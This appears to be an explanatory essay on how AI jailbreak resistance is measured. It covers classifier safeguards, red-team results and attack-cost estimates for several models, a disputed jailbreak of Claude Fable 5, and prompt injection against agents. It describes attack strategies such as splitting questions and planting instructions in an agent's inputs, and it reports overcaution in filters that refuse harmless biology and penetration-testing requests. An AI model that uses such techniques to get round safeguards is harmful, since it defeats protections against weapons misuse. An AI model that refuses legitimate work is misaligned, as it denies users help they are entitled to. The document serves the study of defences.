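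Willison objected to the target because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Nine of the reports on the prototype answered more than six of the ten questions at half detail. Whether the prototype failed depends on whether an attacker needs every answer or only one.

### A cheaper system in 2026

Each of the 2025 classifiers checked only the prompt or only the answer. An attacker could disguise a question to get it past the first, then get past the second by having the model answer in terms that were unclear without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the prompt. This took more computing power, so Anthropic then added a less demanding first stage before it, which in the final version is a probe.

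Red-teamers attacked each version. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Queries | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
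| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attempts to break the final version took about 1,736 hours in total. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find, and nobody got all eight answers.

These counts are small. At the 2025 design's rate of one high-risk attack per 53,000 queries, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The table is therefore strong evidence that the final version is cheaper, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break.

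The research also provides some of the evidence about layers that the earlier arithmetic lacked. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. Layers that work in different ways seem to miss different attacks, at least when the attacker hasn't targeted the combination. But adaptive automated methods have beaten strong classifiers, including the two-stage version in the table.

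### Four models under the same attacks

Anthropic organised those tests of its own system. Timm and colleagues put models from four companies through the same attacks, so their results are easier to compare. The 67 building blocks for their attacks combine into more than 100 million variants, of which they tested 1,500. A program drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the 23 ways of presenting a request, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

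The researchers tested the attacks with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions that had few legitimate uses and had been reviewed by outside experts. The other half openly stated a harmful aim. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

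| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per random one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The averages for Grok and Gemini are the amount spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, so FAR.AI must have spent about $3,650 on Grok (63 jailbreaks at an average of $58) and $5,000 on Gemini. The lowest price was $24, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives for cyberattacks with Grok. All these prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out the work of building it.

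The precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the share it covers, so it matters little that 1,500 attacks are only 0.0015% of 100 million. Since 63 of 1,000 random attacks succeeded on Grok, about 5% to 8% of all the variants probably work on it, and the range would be the same for a catalogue of a trillion. The random attacks also found the same weak points as the expert's. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models with the five domains, the rank correlation between their success rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the expert was far more efficient. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

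The correlation doesn't cover Claude or GPT, which had no universal jailbreaks to compare, or the adaptive attacks that the study left out.

### Where the $14,200 comes from

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues imagine one who tries each candidate on eight requests and, if it works on at least half, tests it on 103 in total. That many are enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is roughly

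price per request × requests per candidate × candidates per success,

with an increase if the successful candidates are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one trick are hardly easier to find than one. This comes to between $102 and $206 per domain for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. Biology is the exception, as none of the random attacks was universal there against either model.

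When no attack succeeds, the number of candidates per success is unknown, so Timm and colleagues calculate as if three had succeeded, by the same reasoning as the 3/n limit for a test without failures. At three successes in 1,000, an attacker would have to try 333 candidates on average, at an estimated cost of $14,200. The researchers say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much, if a universal jailbreak exists.

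The bound applies to someone who draws attacks from this catalogue at random. A success rate of 0.3% would allow 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million variants, and an attacker who knows roughly where to look could find one much sooner than by drawing at random.

The $14,200 bound may also be too high for an attacker who searches efficiently. The report gives the same figure for an attacker who screens candidates on eight requests and for one who runs the full test on every candidate. But screening cut the estimated cost of breaking Grok and Gemini by a factor of 5 to 11. If it saved as much against the two stronger models, the bound would fall to between $1,300 and $3,100. Those models would still be much harder to break than Grok and Gemini, but the gap would no longer be "over a hundredfold".

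The automatic graders introduced an error in the other direction, missing 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in 600 answers that people checked. At that rate, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured average of 75%, so Grok and Gemini probably have more universal jailbreaks than the table lists. For the stronger developers, people checked 200 answers from the earlier models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no jailbreaks.

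FAR.AI turned its tests into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which a developer meets if no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds reliably gets dangerous help from its model. The defences needed are all publicly described and already used by other companies. They include filters on prompts and answers, probes, and checks on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Timm and colleagues say that failing the standard shows a developer has left out protection that others already have, but that meeting it doesn't make a model secure. This is a sensible use for a test built from known attacks, since such a test can't rule out unknown ones.

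### The Fable 5 jailbreaks

Claude Fable 5 was the subject of a dispute over a jailbreak a month before FAR.AI tested it. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone until 1 July.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked routine defensive work that the filters blocked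 only as a precaution, but none of the abilities that made the model unusually dangerous. Its earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, but that somebody probably would in the future.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though Moussouris, who also read the report, agreed that the model had worked as intended. Outsiders who have the report can also check the comparison with other models, but it doesn't show what a more determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique.

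Other people reported jailbreaks in the same week. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he said were harmful answers about hacking and chemistry. Anthropic replied that the answers didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Hall's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026) describes tests by 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI. On the first day, 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The withdrawal interrupted the tests, so 11 is a minimum.

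FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Opus 4.8 either, although 0DIN had 91 that worked on it in some way. Both results can be true if most of 0DIN's jailbreaks get only certain kinds of answer. The two groups also tested different versions of Fable 5. Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and FAR.AI tested the model two weeks after that.

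### Grading a jailbreak

The government had no agreed way to decide whether the Amazon report justified withdrawing a model. Anthropic's draft severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, is meant to provide one for hacking. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up the scores for the four criteria to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the developer can't quickly repair the weakness, but they can't lower it.

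If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon jailbreak would probably be at level 0, because it took attackers no further than the tools they already had. Scoring jailbreaks by what they add makes sense for deciding what to repair first. But the same output gets a lower score whenever another company releases a model that can produce it, so if protections weakened generally, every individual jailbreak could score low. The scale doesn't measure whether the existing danger is acceptable.

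### Tests since July

Developers have replaced most of these models, so FAR.AI's prices are already partly out of date. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with weapons. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these figures don't contradict FAR.AI's, but they show that the best models still sometimes give harmful answers.

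Rankings also vary with the test and the model version. F5, which sells security products, ranked Grok 4.7 third and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. Grok's developer may have improved the model's protections since version 4.5, or F5's attacks may target different weaknesses. A universal jailbreak for cyberattacks was also found for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test.

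### The price in refused requests

Even when a system refuses very few requests, most of those it refuses are harmless. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attempt to get help with a weapon. A system that refuses 0.05% of requests refuses 50 in 100,000, so at least 49 of them are harmless. Anthropic can accept this because the harm it wants to prevent is so great and 99.95% of requests go through.

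The average means little for some users, such as biologists. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, a filter diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and the number of diverted biology questions fell by about 85%. Students and doctors benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biologists and drug developers.

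FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, when the model was still diverting nearly everything in biology. A filter that broad is hard to get past, but it is also close to a guardrail that blocks every prompt. FAR.AI's table has no column for wrongly refused requests, and its July result doesn't show how well the narrower August filter resists the same attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on 1 December, presents an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which makes it harder to do well by refusing too much.

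In computer security, the conflict is worse. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The repair after the Amazon report made the system flag more harmless coding requests. Fable 5's filters also block penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash against the restrictions from AI researchers, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the loss of access for his work "appalling".

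Refusals can also reduce safety. A defender who can't use the best model to find a flaw may leave it for an attacker with a different model to find. The prices in FAR.AI's table don't account for this risk.

### From weapons questions to agents

The strongest results are for chatbots that refuse to explain how to make weapons. Three features of that task make it easier to defend, and an agent with broad duties has none of them.

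Questions about dangerous weapons cover a narrow subject, and few people have a legitimate reason to ask them, so a developer can describe most of the subject in writing and accept blocking some related questions. But an agent that manages software or email needs to take the same actions that an attacker wants. Anthropic's list of hacking-related uses puts breaking into systems and developing exploits in a category where only "context" separates legitimate work from crime, meaning who is doing it and with whose permission. The exchange that a classifier reads often doesn't contain that information.

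A weapons project also takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues give an example in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting every answer is about 1 in 165 for ten steps and 1 in 27,000 for twenty. This overstates the protection, because the steps aren't independent and an attacker can ask again. But an agent that can send a payment or delete a database may do harm in a single step, and the attacker's chance of success is then 60%.

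Finally, the attacker in these tests is the user, who has to ask for something dangerous. In a prompt injection, the user makes an ordinary request, and the attacker's instructions may look just as ordinary, such as an instruction to forward a file. A filter trained to recognise content about nerve agents has nothing to detect in such an instruction. Dziemian and colleagues' contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 agent settings, although it was among the most resistant models they attacked.

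Sharma and colleagues tested only a chatbot with questions chosen in advance, and they leave open how well their classifiers would work elsewhere. Timm and colleagues sent chat messages and gave the models no tools. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences between leading models in separate tests of agents, with open-weight models doing worst. But nobody has yet published a price for hijacking an agent that is comparable to FAR.AI's prices for jailbreaking a chatbot.
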